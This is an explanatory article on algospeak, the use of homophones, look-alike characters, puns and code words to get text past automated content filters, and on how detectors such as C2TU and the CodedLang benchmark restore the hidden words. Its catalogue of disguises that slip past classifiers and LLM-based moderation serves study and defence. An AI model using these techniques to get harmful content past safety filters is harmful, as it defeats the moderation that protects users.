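# Homophones, homographs and puns that evade AI content filters, and how detectors recover the meaning

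## How content filters read text and why disguised words get past them

A content filter is a program that checks text against rules about what people may post, send or ask for. Social networks, forums, online games, e-mail services and chatbots use them. When a text appears to break a rule, the filter blocks it, hides it, shows it to fewer people or passes it to a human moderator. Writers who expect a filter to stop a particular word often replace it with another, such as "seggs" for "sex", "corn" for "porn" or "unalive" for "kill" or "dead". Most human readers recover the meaning at once, but software often fails to.

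The target word is the word the writer wants the reader to recover, and the surface word is the word or string that appears in the text. In a post about the "corn industry", "corn" may be the surface word and "porn" the target word. A detector has to work out the target word and substitute it for the surface word, a step called restoration.

The wider habit has been called algospeak, a blend of "algorithm" and "speak", since about 2021. The journalist Taylor Lorenz brought the term to a large audience in an April 2022 Washington Post article, which Language Log's *Algospeak* quotes. Lorenz used it for wording meant to keep moderation systems from removing posts or ranking them lower. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines it more strictly as changing the surface of a message (spelling, sound, choice of words, emojis) so that the intended audience can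 still recover the meaning but fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it. A writer who disguises a word too heavily loses readers, so the text has to keep some clue to the target word, whether in its sound, its shape, the rest of the sentence or a convention that readers share. A detector can use the same clues if it has access to them.

### Three kinds of filter

The oldest kind of filter is the word list, which searches each message for strings the operator has forbidden. Better versions allow exceptions, so that they stop "butt" but let "butter" through, or ignore spaces and punctuation. A list is fast and cheap to run, and a moderator can always tell why it stopped a message. But it also stops harmless words that contain a forbidden string. In the early years of the internet, filters blocked messages that mentioned the English town of Penistone, and this kind of mistake became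 a standing joke.

E-mail filters were the first to face disguised words. Words such as "free" and "congratulations" are good indicators of spam, and early filters with hand-written rules caught them easily, according to Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016) in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*. Spammers then disguised the words with spellings like "f-r-e-e". When engineers retrained their filters and the trick stopped working, spammers moved on to another.

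A trained classifier replaces the list with a statistical model. People label thousands of texts as acceptable or not, and the model learns to reproduce their labels, then scores new texts. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is the classifier researchers have examined most often. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) describes its scores as estimates of the probability that a reader would perceive an attribute, such as toxicity or profanity, in the text. Perspective's developers trained it on annotated material from online forums and compressed a large multilingual model into smaller, faster networks. The operator chooses a threshold and either removes texts that score above it or sends them to a moderator.

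The newest kind of filter is a general-purpose language model, like those behind chatbots, which the operator asks to judge a text against a written policy. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable such verdicts are, for example, the model receives a toxicity policy, the text and an instruction to rate the text from 1 to 5. The policy's entry for "implicit toxicity" expressly covers coded language and dog whistles (phrases with a second meaning for insiders). Under the policy, academic discussion, quotation for analysis and genuine questions are not toxic in themselves. An operator can change such a filter by editing the English text of its policy, but the filter needs more computation for each message than older kinds do.

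Social platforms usually filter posts before they reach an audience. TikTok, for instance, runs every upload through automated checks, and human moderators review what the software marks as a possible violation. With a chatbot, an input classifier checks the user's message before the chatbot answers it. Because the classifier has to run on every message, it is often a much smaller model than the chatbot, so the chatbot can interpret a disguised word that the classifier missed.

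### The disguises and their names

Linguists have names for most of the ways in which one word can stand in for another.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophone | A word that sounds the same as another but has a different spelling | "ouid" for "weed", with "oui" as in French |
| Near-homophone | A word whose sound is close to the target word's but not identical | "seggs" for "sex" |
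| Homograph | One written form with two or more meanings | "bank", beside a river or full of money |
| Homoglyph | A character that looks like another character | the zero in "cl0sed" |
| Homographic pun | Wordplay on two meanings of one written form | "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" |
| Heterographic pun | Wordplay in which the surface word resembles a differently spelled target word in sound | "Seven days without food make one weak" (target word: "week") |
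| Code word | An ordinary word to which a group gives a hidden meaning, with no need for a likeness in sound or spelling | "music festival" for a street protest |

"Homograph" means different things in linguistics and computer security. In linguistics, it is one spelling with several meanings, like "bank". In computer security, a "homograph attack" uses look-alike characters, called homoglyphs, for example by replacing a Latin letter in a web address with a similar Cyrillic one. Detectors need very different methods for the two. A detector can resolve homoglyphs with a table of similar-looking characters, but a homograph contains no odd characters, so the detector can only determine its meaning from context.

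A linguist in PBS's *Is social media censorship unaliving language* explains that "seggs" replaces the unvoiced k sound in "sex" with a voiced g. Because the two words sound slightly different, "seggs" is an imperfect heterographic pun, whereas a pun on "weak" and "week" is perfect because they sound exactly alike.

Real examples do not always fit in one row. "Corn" is a near-homophone of "porn" because they differ by a single consonant. But "corn" is also a dictionary word, so once enough people adopt the substitution, it has two meanings and behaves as a homograph. Comparing sounds can link it to "porn" but cannot determine whether a post is about farming. "Unalive" fits none of the rows well. It is a new synonym made from a prefix and an adjective that make its meaning clear. In an interview on WILL's *From cool to selfie to slay*, the linguist Adam Aleksic traces it to a 2013 Spider-Man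 meme and a 2018 Roblox meme, after which a mental-health community on TikTok began using it seriously. Researchers have finer classifications, including the seven-class one that Fillies and colleagues use.

### Why each kind of filter fails

A word list catches only the spellings it contains, so a list with "sex" misses "seggs". The operator can add "seggs", but that works only until the next respelling. Adding "corn", a stand-in for "porn", is worse because it also blocks recipes that mention corn.

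Sperduti and Moreo (2025) conclude in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that correction and normalisation tools, which a filter could run before searching the text, do not solve the problem of misspelled text in general. This is partly because nobody has an agreed definition of a misspelling or of a "normal" text. For example, "labor" and "labour" are both correct. They also note that some misspellings are meant to get past moderation tools and spam filters while people can still read them without much effort. A corrector built for accidental typos may do little with these deliberate disguises, and it would probably leave "corn" unchanged because the word is spelled correctly.

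A classifier's trouble starts earlier, when it takes in the text. Most modern language software cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and splitting rare strings, so "sex" is one piece while "seggs" might become "seg" and "gs". Everything the model learned about "sex" in training is attached to that one piece, and the fragments of "seggs" carry little of it. "Corn" causes the opposite problem because it is a familiar piece, and nearly all the training texts that contained it were harmless.

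Two studies tested this on Perspective API. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) compared the toxicity scores of sentences containing plain drug names, such as "marijuana", with those of the same sentences using euphemisms, such as "weed". The plain versions had higher or comparable scores, which suggests that a euphemism can help a post past the filter but does not always do so. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* tested 7,665 sentences, made by filling templates with coded terms, slurs and the standard names of groups. Oddly, the slurs scored as less toxic on average than the neutral group names, especially the antisemitic slurs. The paper's suggested explanation is that the classifier does not recognise what some of these terms refer to. If that is right, the score depends heavily on which words appeared in the training data and in what contexts,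 and coded terms are the extreme case. Both measurements are several years old and concern one service, but the mechanism is general.

A language model is trained on far more text, including many discussions of algospeak, and handles misspellings much better. It typically fails by taking disguised words literally. Fillies and colleagues wrote twenty short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised more and more words in each, starting with the most telling. They then asked language models whether the result was misinformation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still flagged more than 80% of the sentences at the heaviest of five levels of respelling. When code words were used instead, 80% of the sentences passed at the fourth level. Asked to reconstruct the original words, the same model recovered most of the respelled and sound-based ones, but it recovered a single unfamiliar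 code word only 40% of the time.

Those are short, isolated sentences, and current models are much stronger. But some posts are hard to interpret because the text lacks the necessary information. If a group agreed last week that "music festival" means a protest, and a member writes only that the music festival was loud, a reader cannot tell from the post that it is about a protest.

### Who disguises words

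Some people disguise words to hide abuse. Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (VOX-Pol, 2025) examines the comments under one TikTok video about Elon Musk's gesture at an event for Donald Trump's inauguration. The video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments within days. Alongside praise and argument, the comments included emojis, numbers and symbols that stood for neo-Nazi ideas or demeaned ethnic groups. Some commenters explained to newcomers how to use the codes properly.

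Other people disguise words because they have had trouble with a filter, or expect to, even though their subject is legitimate. For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023), Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed nineteen TikTok creators in the summer of 2022, whom they found by searching for well-known algospeak terms such as "seggs", "corn" and "le$bean" (for "lesbian"). Most had received formal violations, for instance for nudity, harassment or dangerous acts, and several had lost videos or accounts. According to the researchers, all of those violations were for benign material. One participant, a sex educator, used an emoji to keep a lesson from counting as adult content. Another, who posted about books, disguised the word "murder" when discussing fiction. The study helps explain why people use algospeak, but it is weak evidence of how often TikTok errs, because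 the sample is small, includes only people who already used algospeak, and lacks TikTok's side of each case.

In India, the doctor and sexual health educator Tanaya Narendra has the same motive. She spells "sex" as "SEGGS" in subtitles because Meta had told her that it would stop recommending her account to people who did not follow it, Hindustan Times reported in August 2026. Narendra tells patients to use the correct words for their bodies and dislikes having to write otherwise. News coverage is also affected. In the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*, the German broadcaster DW says that its coverage of Nazi-era history and terrorism often sets off automated flags. YouTube's *Best practices for creating advertiser friendly content* says that its systems sometimes make mistakes, and offers creators a human review of advertising decisions.

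Disguising words also causes problems for the people who do it. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, which deals with advice on safer drug use, warns that coded wording can blur the information or keep it from the people looking for it. The comedian Alex Pearlman, who began calling Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several videos, complains in BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) that much of the audience will not know who is meant. In *We are going to kill "unalive"*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026) points to readers whose own filters, set up to avoid distressing subjects, also miss the disguised words.

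A detector can receive the same disguised word from a harasser and from a nurse. Restoring the original word shows the moderator what the text is about, but the moderator must still judge whether it breaks a rule.

### Filters that may not exist

A given disguise may not be evading a real filter. A YouTube spokesperson told BBC News that the company has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok said much the same. But particular words can still cost a YouTube video its ad revenue. In April 2024, YouTube announced that its advertising guidelines would give examples of the "extreme profanity" and slurs that have this effect, though the guidelines also tell creators that context matters. Creators have other reasons for suspicion, even where they are wrong about the mechanism. BBC News notes that TikTok told moderators to suppress certain kinds of users, according to leaked documents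 from 2019, and that Meta openly suppressed political content between 2023 and 2025.

Users sometimes seem to be wrong about what platforms censor. In August 2025 thousands of people in the United States posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles when they meant protests against immigration raids. Aleksic found no evidence that the platforms were suppressing news of the protests. The code word made viewers feel like insiders, so they engaged with the videos more, and the videos' success then persuaded people that the censorship was real. A few of the creators whom Klug and colleagues interviewed also doubted that the hidden penalties others feared were real, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

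A disguised word is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, since it may show only that the writer has heard a rumour. The 2021 euphemism study similarly notes that "weed" may be the ordinary name for the drug in some circles.

### Precision, recall and F1

Three numbers describe how well a filter works. In this example, a forum that forbids advertisements for porn receives ten messages. Four are such advertisements, two using the word "porn" and two using "corn" instead. The other six are harmless and include a parent's question about blocking porn on a phone and two recipes for corn. A word list that contains only "porn" flags three messages: the two advertisements that use the word and the parent's question.

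Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, here 2 of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of bad items that the filter flags, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

Accuracy, the share of all ten messages that the filter classified correctly, would be misleading because a filter that never flagged anything would still get six of them right.

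Suppose the operator now adds "corn" to the list. The filter catches both disguised advertisements but also blocks both recipes, so it flags seven messages, four of them bad. Recall rises to 1.00, precision falls to 0.57, and F1 rises to 0.73, even though the filter now blocks half of the harmless messages instead of one in six. F1 ignores the harmless messages that a filter correctly lets through. On a real platform, where recipes vastly outnumber such advertisements, the new entry would produce mostly false alarms.

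## Telling what kind of disguise a text contains

A detector first has to identify the kind of disguise, because a method that recovers one kind can be useless against another. For example, comparing sounds can recover "sex" from "seggs" but not "protest" from "music festival". Four questions, asked in order, help narrow down the kind of disguise.

1. Is the surface form a real word or phrase? A dictionary lookup usually answers this. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the software must first decide where each word begins and ends.
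2. Does it fit its sentence? "Corn" fits a recipe but not a post about film performers.
3. Does reading it aloud give another word? Software can convert the string to a phonetic spelling and look for words that sound similar.
4. Does it look like another word, for instance because a zero has replaced an "o"?

The detector checks whether a word fits its sentence before checking what it sounds like, because most short words sound like several others. "Corn" is as close in sound to "born" and "horn" as it is to "porn", so a detector that ignored the sentence would mistake many ordinary words for disguises.

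| What the detector finds | Example | How to recover the target word |
|---|---|---|
| Not a word, but sounds like one | "seggs" | Match by sound |
| Not a word, but looks like one | "cl0sed" | Replace the look-alike characters |
| A real word that does not fit but sounds like one that would | "corn" in a post about film performers | Match by sound, then try each candidate in the sentence |
| A real word that fits in another of its dictionary senses | "weed" in a post about smoking | Choose between the known meanings |
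| A real word or phrase with a hidden meaning that no dictionary lists | "music festival" for a protest | Compare many uses of the phrase |

A language model can attempt any of these, but a phrase like "music festival" can pass all four questions without raising suspicion.

Some disguises have several layers. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorted disguises in English posts from TikTok and Bluesky into 11 classes, and 257 of the 1,737 disguised expressions (14.8%) belonged to more than one. In "161", for example, the digits give the alphabet positions of the letters AFA, which stand for "Anti-Fascist Action". A detector therefore has to repeat its checks after decoding each layer.

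The mix of disguises also varies between platforms. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied posts about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. Of the distinct toxic expressions that their software found on the Chinese network Weibo, 26.5% were slang or memes, 6.6% were abbreviations, 5.0% used substitutes based on sound, shape or symbols, and 1.8% used emojis. On Reddit, substitutes based on sound, shape or symbols made up only 0.3%. These figures are minimums because they exclude posts that the software missed. Zhang and colleagues propose a separate tool for each type: a slang list updated weekly, a table of abbreviations, a converter for sounds and look-alike characters, and an emoji classifier. They have not shown how well the tools would work together.

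Some evidence suggests that learning to identify disguises helps a detector. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to sort Chinese text messages into fraud, gambling, pornography and harmless messages. During training the model also had to mark each disguised string, name its kind and write out the restored message. A simplified version of the system reached 82.9% accuracy, which fell to 73.8% without the marks and kinds and to 78.6% without the restored text. But the researchers removed the marks and kinds together, so the gain may come mostly from learning where the disguise is.

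### The CodedLang reviews

Chinese customers abroad sometimes disguise complaints about restaurants. RADII's *Disappointed Chinese Diners Are Writing Google Maps Business Reviews in Secret Codes* traces the habit to a change that let businesses hide negative reviews on Google. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) introduces CodedLang, a dataset of 7,744 Chinese reviews of businesses in the United States. Of these reviews, 900 contain coded language, which includes any deliberate disguise that a reader has to decode, not only code words.

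Coded reviews are rare. In a pilot study, the researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. At that rate, they would have had to read about 255,000 reviews to find 900, more than twice the number of Chinese reviews they had.

Instead, they searched the whole collection for known disguised strings. They started with a seed dictionary of 100 entries, which they made by marking the disguised strings in the pilot's coded reviews and in 23 examples from news reports and social media. They checked the search results by hand, added any new disguised strings to the dictionary and searched again, until a round turned up nothing new. They also checked reviews whose English machine translation contained stray pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin pronunciation in Latin letters, because this suggested that the translator had failed on a word. They took further entries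 from an existing dictionary of homophones from Chinese social networks.

The 900 coded reviews make up 11.6% of the dataset only because the researchers searched for them. The pilot's 0.35% is a better estimate of how common such reviews are, although it is based on 19 cases and the data stop in 2022. The search also favours disguises that resemble known ones, so a detector may do worse on new disguises than it does on CodedLang.

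Wan and colleagues sorted the disguises into seven classes and assigned each disguised string to the class that seemed most prominent. The table shows how many reviews contain each class and how well one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, identified it.

| Class | Example | Reviews | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone that forms a real phrase | "fried chicken" (chǎo jī) for "super" (chāojí) | 333 | 0.47 |
| Homophone that forms no real phrase | "grey often" (huī cháng) for "very" (fēicháng) | 292 | 0.59 |
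| Letters or phonetic symbols in place of characters | "rmb" for rénmínbì, the Chinese currency | 200 | 0.51 |
| Emoji | emojis read as "spicy chicken" (là jī) for "trash" (lājī) | 48 | 0.42 |
| Cipher, with no clear literal meaning | a jumble of letters and characters | 47 | 0.74 |
| Likeness in shape | 口乞 for 吃 ("eat") | 34 | 0.48 |
| Sound across languages | "newspaper eat" for "not tasty" | 7 | 0.40 |

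Most of the "homophones" in the study are actually near-homophones, because their tones or consonants differ from the target word's. Other researchers have divided Chinese sound substitutions alone into four kinds.

### How "newspaper eat" comes to mean "not tasty"

"Newspaper" and "eat" are both real words, but together they do not form a phrase or fit a restaurant review. Reading them aloud in English does not reveal another meaning, and they do not look like other words. A detector that works only in English could flag them as odd but could not explain them.

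The detector can decode "newspaper eat" by translating each word into Chinese. "Newspaper" becomes bào (报) and "eat" becomes chī (吃). Bào chī is nonsense in Chinese too, but it sounds like bù hǎo chī (不好吃), "not tasty", said quickly, because bù and hǎo run together into something like bào. The reviewer first replaced the phrase with a near-homophone and then translated the result into English, so the detector has to undo the translation before it can compare sounds.

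Detectors may not need to work out the phrase's meaning for much longer. Shanghai Information Office's *'Newspaper eat'* (2024) says that bào has come to mean "not good" in Chinese online slang, and a detector can look up a disguise that well known.

Some other reviews use a disguise that none of the four questions can identify. RADII describes a poem that praises a restaurant, but the first characters of the lines spell out "not tasty, don't come". Each line uses ordinary words in their ordinary senses. CodedLang has no class for this, and a detector would need a separate check for messages hidden by position.

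### How well language models detect coded reviews

Wan and colleagues gave five language models a definition of coded language, with examples, and asked them whether each review contained any. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1, 0.78, with precision of 0.77 and recall of 0.79. Gemini-2.5-Flash had an F1 of 0.77, with higher recall (0.92) but lower precision (0.67). If these figures cover the whole dataset, Gemini found about 117 more coded reviews than DeepSeek and wrongly flagged about 196 more ordinary ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, had the highest precision, 0.80, but missed more than half of the coded reviews.

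On ordinary traffic, precision would probably be far lower. DeepSeek's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews. At the same rates, if 0.35% of 100,000 reviews were coded, it would catch about 280 of those 350 and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, so only one flag in twelve would be right. Actual precision may be higher, because some of CodedLang's uncoded reviews came from the dictionary search and are unusually confusing.

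All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Firoozfar and colleagues tested newer ones on 800 CodedLang reviews, about half of them coded, and found that it helped to include a list of 11 ways people disguise words in the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 80.7% of the reviews correctly with the list and 71.9% without it. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 70.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 54.9% to 62.9% for DeepSeek V4, while guessing would score about 50%. These results are not comparable with the F1 of 0.78, because the mix of reviews, the instructions and the measure differ. An incomplete list can also hurt performance. On English posts, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with two older classifications than with no list.

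Wan and colleagues also tested whether restoring the target words helps models understand a review, by asking them to guess its star rating. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error was 0.68 on coded reviews, 0.55 after the researchers restored the target words, and 0.52 on uncoded reviews. Restoration helped the two smallest models even more but made almost no difference to Gemini or DeepSeek.

### Why real phrases are harder to classify

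DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on homophones that form a real phrase (F1 0.47) than on those that don't (0.59), probably because a real phrase has a literal meaning that a model can accept. Restaurants do serve fried chicken, so "fried chicken" in a review doesn't look suspicious even when the writer means "super". "Grey often" makes no literal sense, which prompts a reader to look for another meaning.

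The two classes also differ in how closely they match their target words in sound. Wan and colleagues measured this by counting the changes needed to turn one pronunciation into the other, relative to length. The average in pinyin was 0.49 for real phrases and 0.30 for the others. Real phrases may therefore have been harder for DeepSeek partly because they sound less like their targets, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of their being real phrases.

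The order also differs between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash shows the same pattern as DeepSeek, with 0.59 for real phrases and 0.70 for the rest, but GPT-5-mini reverses it, with 0.63 for real phrases and 0.59 for the rest.

The scores for the small classes need even more caution. DeepSeek's recall on disguises that work by sound across languages was 1.00, but there were only seven such reviews, and one miss would have cut it to 0.86. Its precision was 0.25, so about 21 of the 28 reviews it put in this class did not belong there. There were 34 reviews for likeness in shape and fewer than 50 each for emojis and ciphers, so differences between models in these classes could also be due to a handful of examples. The cipher score, the highest in the table, shows only that DeepSeek could recognise enciphered text, since Wan and colleagues did not try to decode it.

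### Disguise, dialect, slang and typing errors

A puzzling string may be dialect, jargon or mixed language rather than a disguise. Wan and colleagues count such text as coded only if the writer deliberately hid the meaning. Their two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews were coded, and their recurring disagreements were mostly about dialect. One candidate, 里格楞 (li ge leng), looked like characters chosen for their sound, but it turned out to be a Beijing dialect term for "pull strings", so the researchers labelled it uncoded. A detector with only a standard Mandarin dictionary would class it as a non-word and look for a target word that does not exist. Checking dialect and slang dictionaries first would prevent some of these mistakes.

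Slang and playful spelling are harder to separate from disguise, even for the researchers. The most frequent coded string in CodedLang, appearing 102 times, is dī ("drip") in place of the common particle de. Writers use this spelling to sound cute, and it hides nothing that a filter is meant to catch. "Rmb" is an everyday abbreviation. A model that does well on CodedLang has therefore learned to spot unusual writing in general, only some of which is evasive.

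Typing errors can look like disguises. Most people type Chinese by entering pinyin without tones and picking a character from a list, so a slip often produces a homophone or near-homophone. *DISC* (2024), a paper on spelling correction, cites an estimate from 2010 that 83% of Chinese spelling errors involve sound and 48% involve shape, with many involving both. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) list pairs of sounds that speakers with some regional accents mix up when typing. One pair is "h" and "f", which are also swapped in huī cháng for fēicháng, one of CodedLang's standard examples of a disguise. *GUIDE* also warns against correcting deliberate puns, such as "money road" (钱途) for "future prospects" (前途), which are both pronounced qiántú.

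Deliberate and accidental misspellings are also hard to tell apart in English. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) separate spellings that reflect pronunciation ("workin"), spellings that are probably deliberate ("l8" for "late") and probable accidents ("certianly", or "shpuld", where the finger hit the key next to "o"). They note that nobody can establish a writer's intention from text alone. A detector has only the text here, so it can only guess from clues in the spelling, such as a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, which suggests a slip, or a digit in the middle of a word, which suggests a deliberate choice.

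Treating every odd form as suspicious harms people who are hiding nothing. Huang and colleagues note that harmless text messages also contain typos and variant characters. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on the same requests in several dialects of English. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English, so the filter was reacting to particular features, not to dialect itself. Training a detector to catch disguises can also increase false alarms. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), training GPT-4o-mini on just ten disguised examples raised its detection rate from under 60% to over 98% for two kinds of disguise. However, its false alarm rate on normal Chinese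 text rose from 2% to more than 30%.

A detector can often recover the intended word without determining whether a misspelling was deliberate, because the word is the same either way. Intent matters when a moderator decides what to do about the writer. But if the detector mistakes a dialect word for a misspelling, the recovery itself fails, because the detector replaces a word that was already correct.

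## Recovering a known word from its sound or shape

Restoring a disguised word is easiest when the word is already on the operator's blocklist. A detector can first find every listed word that the text could stand for, then use the rest of the sentence to reject the wrong ones. Extra candidates from the first step do little harm because the second step can remove them, but the second step can't recover a word that the first one missed.

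*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a system of this kind for Chinese, called C2TU. The system combines a table of sounds, a word list and an existing language model. It needs no training of its own and no written instructions for the language model. A later revision of the paper added tests with newer models.

### Listing every word the text could stand for

C2TU starts with a homophone graph, a network of characters in which each link joins two that sound alike. To build it, Ma and colleagues looked up the pinyin of every Chinese character in their test data, dropped the tones, and linked every pair whose pinyin then matched.

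Identical pinyin would miss many real substitutions, so the graph has extra links. Some characters have several readings, and C2TU links two characters if any reading of one matches any reading of the other. It also links sounds that speakers of some regional varieties confuse:

- n and l, as in nán (男, "male") and lán (蓝, "blue")
- zh and z, ch and c, and sh and s, as in shān (山, "mountain") and sān (三, "three")
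- final -ng and -n, as in yīng (应, "should") and yīn (因, "reason")

Each character also has a link to itself, so C2TU can still match a word when the writer has disguised only part of it.

The graph for the main test has 3,613 characters and 141,683 links, or about 39 per character. With so many sound-alikes, a match in sound is weak evidence unless something else narrows the choice.

Much of this narrowing comes from the word list, which for the main test contained 387 toxic words, all in undisguised form. Ma and colleagues had to clean an existing list, because some disguises have become so common that its compilers had included them as words. One is "spicy chicken" (辣鸡, là jī) for "rubbish" (垃圾, lājī), which they say is even more common on social media than the word it replaces. They changed such entries back to the original word and removed the duplicates. Otherwise C2TU might have "restored"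 one disguise to another.

C2TU then compares each run of characters in the text with every listed word of the same length. The run becomes a candidate if each of its characters is linked to the character in the same position in the listed word.

| In the text | Listed word | Why they match | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spicy chicken" (辣鸡, là jī) | "rubbish" (垃圾, lājī) | Both syllables are the same without tones | Yes, if the writer is insulting something |
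| "clean" (干净, gānjìng) | "troll" (杠精, gàngjīng) | The -n/-ng link joins gan and gang, and the second syllables are the same | Almost never |

Single-character words on the list cause the most false matches, because every similar-sounding character becomes a candidate wherever it appears. In an example sentence from Ma and colleagues, the everyday verb "speak" (讲, jiǎng) matches the insult "despicable" (贱, jiàn) because -n and -ng are treated as similar.

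### Letting the sentence choose

For each candidate, C2TU compares two probabilities. One is the probability that the target word would appear in this place, given the rest of the sentence. The other is the same probability for the surface word. C2TU replaces the surface word only if

log P(target | context) − log P(surface | context) > 0

The logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, so a positive result means that the target word is more probable. (Ma and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and replace the word when the result is negative, which is the same test.)

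C2TU has two versions. One uses BERT, an older and fairly small language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. This version hides one character of the word at a time, uses BERT to compute the probability of that character, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the word. Averaging makes scores for short and long words comparable. It does not change whether a candidate passes, because the target and surface words have the same number of characters.

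The other version uses a larger language model of the kind behind chatbots. Such a model predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it. If C2TU used only the model's probability for the word in question, it would ignore everything after that word. In "Spicy chicken film, don't waste your money", "spicy chicken" comes first, so C2TU would have no context for judging it.

Ma and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole sentences. Let X be the sentence as written, X′ the same sentence with the target word in place, and C the context, meaning everything except the word in question. Then

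log P(target | C) − log P(surface | C) = log [P(X′) / P(C)] − log [P(X) / P(C)] = log P(X′) − log P(X)

P(C) is the same in both fractions, so it cancels and the detector never has to calculate it. The detector only needs the probability of each complete sentence, which the language model can compute by multiplying its predicted probabilities from left to right. When Ma and colleagues used only the text before the word instead, C2TU restored fewer sentences correctly on both of their datasets.

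The following numbers are invented to show how the test works. They are base-10 logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a tenfold difference in probability.

| Sentence as written | With the listed word | log P(X) | log P(X′) | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't buy this phone, it's spicy chicken" | "Don't buy this phone, it's rubbish" | −24.0 | −21.5 | +2.5 | Replace |
| "The hotel room was very clean" | "The hotel room was very troll" | −15.0 | −22.0 | −7.0 | Keep |

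People rarely call a phone "spicy chicken", so replacing that phrase with "rubbish" makes the sentence about 300 times more probable. C2TU keeps "clean" because "very troll" is nonsense, even though the two words are a good match in sound.

When a sentence has several candidates, C2TU scores them all, replaces only the one with the largest gain in probability, and then scores the rest again in the changed sentence. It repeats this until no remaining replacement would make the sentence more probable.

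Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone writes "That clean posts nothing but spicy chicken", meaning "That troll posts nothing but rubbish". In the first round "rubbish" scores +2.5, so C2TU replaces "spicy chicken". "Troll" scores −0.3, because the sentence is still too strange for "troll" to improve it. In the second round the sentence contains "rubbish", which makes an insult more likely, so "troll" scores +1.1 and C2TU replaces "clean". A detector that decided everything in one round would have left "clean" in place. Ma and colleagues tried a single round with both versions, and it did worse on both datasets.

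Scoring an existing sentence is much quicker than writing a new one, so even with repeated scoring, C2TU was faster than asking the same language model to write out a corrected sentence. The BERT version was faster still, but less accurate.

### How much the context test helps

The main test used 4,586 sentences from ToxiCloakCN, a benchmark in which software had replaced toxic words with homophones. About 260 of every 10,000 characters were disguised. The table shows each method's results per 10,000 characters.

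| Method | Disguised characters restored correctly | Ordinary characters changed by mistake | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching alone | 202 | 1,874 | 9.74% | 77.83% |
| Matching, then BERT | 142 | 29 | 83.04% | 54.50% |
| Matching, then a larger language model | 167 | 18 | 90.41% | 64.13% |

Matching alone is useless as a filter because it damages almost a fifth of the text. The larger language model removes about 99% of those mistakes but also loses about a sixth of the correct restorations. Matching alone changed 92.74% of the disguised characters but got only 77.83% right, because several listed words can fit the same string and sound alone doesn't show which one was meant.

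The gain from the context test depends heavily on the word list. Ma and colleagues also tested the method on 10,415 sentences from another Chinese collection, COLDataset, with a list of 115 words. Matching alone had a precision of 85.77%. Adding the language model raised precision to 99.70% and lowered recall from 89.11% to 87.66%. An operator with a short list of distinctive words may therefore need the context test much less than one whose list is long or full of one-character words.

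Both tests are easier for C2TU than real posts would be. The software that made the disguises chose its words from the same lists that C2TU later used, apart from the cleaning, so the target word was almost always available. Real users also prefer looser substitutions. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) cites audits of Chinese social media in which near-homophones were the most common way of evading moderation.

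As with the coded restaurant reviews, C2TU's precision would be much lower on ordinary traffic. If disguises were a hundred times rarer than in ToxiCloakCN, C2TU would make fewer than two correct changes for every 18 wrong ones. Ma and colleagues recommend that a person check every post the system flags.

Three people also read the restored versions of 200 sentences. They found no remaining disguised words in 89% of the sentences restored by C2TU with the larger language model, 84% of those restored by C2TU with BERT, and 77% of those restored by the best spelling corrector. These scores are higher than the automatic ones, partly because automatic scoring counts a sensible restoration as wrong if it differs from the original wording. But the readers judged only whether any disguised words remained, so their judgments provide little evidence about ordinary words that the systems wrongly changed.

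### Why a spelling corrector does not do the same job

Chinese spelling correction resembles this task because both replace a wrong character with one that sounds or looks similar, using the sentence to choose it. Ma and colleagues compared C2TU with two spelling correctors and with language models given only an instruction to undo the disguises. In the sentence column, a disguised sentence counts as a success only if the system restored every disguised character and changed nothing else.

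| Method | F1, whole sentences | F1, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| C2TU with a larger language model | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| C2TU with BERT | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Simple-CSC, a spelling corrector | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| SCOPE, a spelling corrector, after training on disguised toxic text | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3, instructed | 0.20 | 0.09 |
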